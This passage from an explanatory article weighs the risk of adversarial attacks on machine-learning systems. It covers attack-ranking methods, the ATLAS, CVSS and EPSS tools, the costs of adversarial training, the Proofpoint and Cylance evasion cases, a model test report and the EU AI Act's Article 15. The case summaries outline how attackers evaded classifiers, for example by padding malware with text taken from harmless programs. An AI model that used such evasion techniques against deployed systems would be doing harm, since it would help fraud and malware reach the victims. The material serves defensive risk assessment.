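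Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six systems from different organisations:

- a model that scores product reviews for an online shop
- a malware classifier for email
- a system that steers traffic in a mobile network
- an image quality ranker
- a controller for satellite beams
- a classifier of product relevance

The attacker chosen for the review model poses as a buyer. The top attack, which scored 5.98, was to submit variations of a review and watch which ones the shop displayed highest. A transfer attack scored 5.59, and an attack that slows the system down came third with 2.85.

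The developers who had answered the questionnaire then said whether they agreed with the top five. Three specialists in adversarial machine learning read the system descriptions and results, discussed them and filled in a joint assessment. Their ratings for overall accuracy averaged 9 out of 10 across the six systems. For individual attacks, they gave 9.2 for the accuracy of the scores and 8.9 for relevance.

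These ratings show that specialists found the rankings sensible, but they are weak evidence that the rankings are right. The specialists had already seen the scores they were judging, and the developers were partly judging their own answers about severity. Having specialists rank the attacks without seeing the scores, or comparing the rankings with real incidents, would be a stronger test.

The database also has weaknesses. A language model extracted the results from papers, with an average accuracy of 0.8 in a manual check of 50 records. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications. Because the success rates come from research papers, they can reflect unrealistic laboratory assumptions. The questionnaire had no question about how many queries the system would allow, and the specialists suggested adding one.

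Shapira and colleagues also show how to update a score after adversarial training, by multiplying it by the attack's success rate against the retrained model. A score of 6.0 and a new success rate of 30% give 1.8. But the original score already includes the success rate against the original model. If that was 60%, the risk has only halved, and the new score should be 3.0. Their method therefore makes the defence look better than it is, and it doesn't account for the retrained model's lower accuracy.

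### ATLAS and severity scores

FRAME is most useful for deciding which attacks to test first. Other tools help with different parts of the problem.

MITRE ATLAS, the public collection of attacks on AI systems, organises them by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining access to a model or preparing adversarial inputs. It also lists techniques, countermeasures and case studies. Engineers can use it to check for attack routes they have missed, including ones that involve no adversarial example. It does not give the probability of an attack or the likely loss.

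The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), now in version 4.0, rates the severity of a security flaw from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the system over a network, what privileges they need and how much damage the flaw allows. It suits flaws that an attacker can exploit reliably. It rates attack complexity only as low or high and has no input for success rate, so an attack that works 5% of the time could get the same score as one that works 95% of the time. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, is developing a related scheme called AIVSS, which accounts for features of AI agents such as autonomy and access to tools.

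The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a publicly listed software vulnerability in the next 30 days. This estimate is closer to the number of attempts in the refund example, but EPSS covers only flaws with an official vulnerability number, which most weaknesses in individual models lack.

| Tool | What it helps to estimate | What it leaves out |
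|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Which routes an attacker might take | Probability and loss |
| CVSS | How severe a particular flaw is | Success rate and number of attempts |
| EPSS | Whether attackers will soon use a listed flaw | Unlisted flaws and the size of the loss |
| FRAME | Which attacks on one system to examine first | Query limits and losses in money |

None of them can replace a test of the whole system. The shop's image model could receive a severe CVSS rating even if staff reviewed every claim, unless someone adjusted the score for that safeguard.

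### The case against robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most organisations do not immediately need a robust model, because they can reduce the risk more cheaply by changing the system around it. They suggest requiring a payment card to register, adding handwritten rules and retraining often enough that old attacks stop working.

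They also recommend having people check a random sample of predictions, which helps estimate how common attacks are. If staff check 1,000 predictions and find no attacks, the true share is probably below 0.3%, provided they would recognise an attack.

Their argument rests on a comparison of costs. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model fails on attacks only as often as it does on other inputs. Leaving out training costs, the two models are equally good when

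$$p\,c_a\,(A-z)=(1-p)\,c_n\,z$$

The left side is the loss the robust model avoids from attacks, and the right side is the loss from its extra errors on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to $z=pA$. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, robustness is then worthwhile only if it reduces accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

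The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If attacks are a hundred times rarer but each costs a hundred times as much, the acceptable loss is still about 0.94 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a bank loan made by mistake, where an honest borrower may return the money but a criminal may already have moved it abroad.

Training costs raise the threshold further. Suppose a robust model costs $800,000 more to train, loses 0.5 points of accuracy and faces the same 1% attack rate. If each error costs $1, the model saves about 0.45 cents per prediction, so it needs about 178 million predictions to recover the extra training cost.

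### What adversarial training costs now

*VanillaBench* lets this comparison include real accuracy figures. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy lost compared with an ordinary model of the same or a related design.

| Test | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 |
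| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. About half of the comparisons use a related design because nobody has published a figure for the exact design. When only exact matches are included, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 13.96 points, while the CIFAR-10 losses rise slightly. The newest robust models in the comparison date from 2024.

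Real robust models also fail on attacks much more often than the formula assumes. If $R$ is the robust accuracy, the saving on attacks becomes $p\,c_a\,R$. With the average figures for CIFAR-10 under L∞ and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust model is worthwhile only if a successful attack costs at least about 14 times as much as an ordinary error. If the costs were equal, attacks would have to make up about 12% of inputs.

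The best models change this result considerably. The leading entry on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, while ordinary networks of a related design reach a clean accuracy of about 95.3%. The robust model is therefore the better choice if an attack does more than about twice as much harm as an ordinary error. This comparison favours the robust model, however, because it was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. Another entry's robust accuracy was first measured at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its design lowered this to 73.10%, so even recent scores can fall after publication.

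Estimates of the computation needed for adversarial training vary widely. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. Raff and colleagues put the total at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training. The ninefold figure is the better guide if the model and dataset stay the same, but the best results come from making both much larger. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train the leading RobustBench model.

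Adversarial training costs very little for a small model. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) reports that a standard run on CIFAR-10 took 1 hour 22 minutes on one GH200, a processor for AI data centres. At an assumed $3 an hour, the run would cost about $4. A faster method in *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) took about half an hour and reached a robust accuracy of 48.64%. But for a model that normally costs $100,000 to train, multiplying the cost by nine would add $800,000.

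Adding computation to adversarial training brings diminishing returns. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that extra computation helps adversarial training less than standard training. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations. In a small study, people also misclassified about 10% of the attacked images, because the attack had changed some of them so much that the original label no longer fitted.

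### A spam filter and an antivirus product

Raff and colleagues examined eight cases, most of them from ATLAS. Their argument holds for Proofpoint's email filter, which researchers evaded by training a surrogate model on scores in the email headers. Proofpoint could make this attack harder by removing the scores, which costs far less than retraining a model and does not lower the filter's accuracy. Raff and colleagues thought no particular remedy was necessary because the attack left other parts of the detection system untouched. They based that claim on Proofpoint's own response, so a test that counted delivered emails would be better evidence.

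The argument fails for the antivirus product Cylance. Researchers reverse-engineered it and found a list that it used to avoid flagging harmless programs. They added text from those programs to malicious files, and Cylance classified the files as harmless. The attack works much like adding good words to spam.

Restricting access would not have helped Cylance, because antivirus companies sell their software to anyone and it runs on the customer's own computer. An attacker can study it there without sending the company any queries. Raff and colleagues conclude that a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies.

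The difference lies mainly in who controls access to the model. Raff and colleagues consider white-box evasion generally impractical, which fits the survey finding that outsiders rarely have white-box access, but they except stolen models and software that customers can take apart. Gmail's file-type model is a similar exception because Google had published its weights.

They also say that governments, banks and companies that supply models to others should consider robustness sooner. They argue that other organisations should still plan for it, because as ordinary security improves, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way left to compromise a system.

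### What a test report should contain

A decision like the shop's requires a report that says more than "60% attack success". The entries below continue the invented example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker and goal | A customer who wants a refund for an undamaged item |
| Access | An ordinary account; sees only whether the shop pays; builds the attack on a surrogate model |
| Budget | One claim per account and $2 per attempt; visible changes allowed |
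| Validity check | Each photograph went through the real upload form, and two people confirmed that it still showed the item |
| System outcome | Of 100 attempts, 50 reached the model, 20 were still valid, 12 fooled the model and 6 led to a refund |
| Uncertainty | The true success rate is probably between 2.2% and 12.6% |
| Retest when | The model, image resizing or review rules change; the weights leak; someone publishes a better attack |

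The attack budget should describe what limits the particular attacker. A fraudster has to pay for accounts but has no reason to keep each pixel within 8/255 of its original value. Counting attacks at each step shows where the system stops them, so the engineer can tell which defence a later change might weaken.

A test of 100 attempts is small, so with six refunds the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2% to 12.6%. At 10,000 attempts a year, that range corresponds to a loss of between $55,000 and $315,000. Both defences are worthwhile near the top of the range, but neither is near the bottom. The shop would need about 2,200 complete attempts to measure a 6% rate to within one percentage point. The range also applies only to the attack the testers used, and a better attack could succeed much more often.

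### What Article 15 requires

Some providers will have a legal duty to address these attacks. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The systems must resist attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning, attacks on confidentiality, and attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

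Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy or perturbation budget. A provider's measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks, so it could rely partly on account checks or human review instead of adversarial training. The Act also requires technical documentation that includes signed and dated test reports, and a report like the shop's would help explain why the provider chose its defence.

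The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, it has postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Many common targets of evasion fall outside Article 15. The list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary spam filters. Its credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and its biometrics category excludes systems that only confirm a person's identity. Cars come under separate vehicle legislation. For many systems in this field, the decision to test will therefore depend on the company's own view of the risk or on other laws.

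### Why companies left models undefended in 2023

Before the Act, few companies seem to have made that decision deliberately. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning. Only one had put a defence in place, only one had tested a model for such attacks before release, and none monitored models for them afterwards.

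Some of them tested in ways that could have been a starting point. One invited colleagues to enter anything they liked and offered a treat to whoever broke the model. But this kind of testing mostly looked for accidental errors, such as negative numbers or unusual formats.

Misunderstandings also led people to underestimate the risk. One interviewee's company offered its models through a public interface, so an outsider could have attacked them by sending queries. But the interviewee believed that adversarial examples would require access to the company's internal systems.

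Interviewees who understood the problem often had nobody to take it to. Data, modelling and security teams worked separately, and each could assume that another was responsible. "There's no person as such, responsible for the security," one interviewee said. Managers and clients set short deadlines and rarely asked for a defence. Someone who made forecasts for a bank said the bank would not accept lower accuracy, because errors cost it money. Several interviewees wanted defences built into the software they already used, but none of them knew of any such tools.

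Mink and colleagues recruited their interviewees on the freelancing website Upwork and did not aim for a representative sample. The interviews also predate most of today's products based on language models, so they cannot show how common these problems are now. But they help explain why a company might never make a calculation like the shop's. The data scientist may know the model's error rate, the security team which accounts attackers use, and the finance department what each fraud costs, but someone has to be responsible for combining this information.
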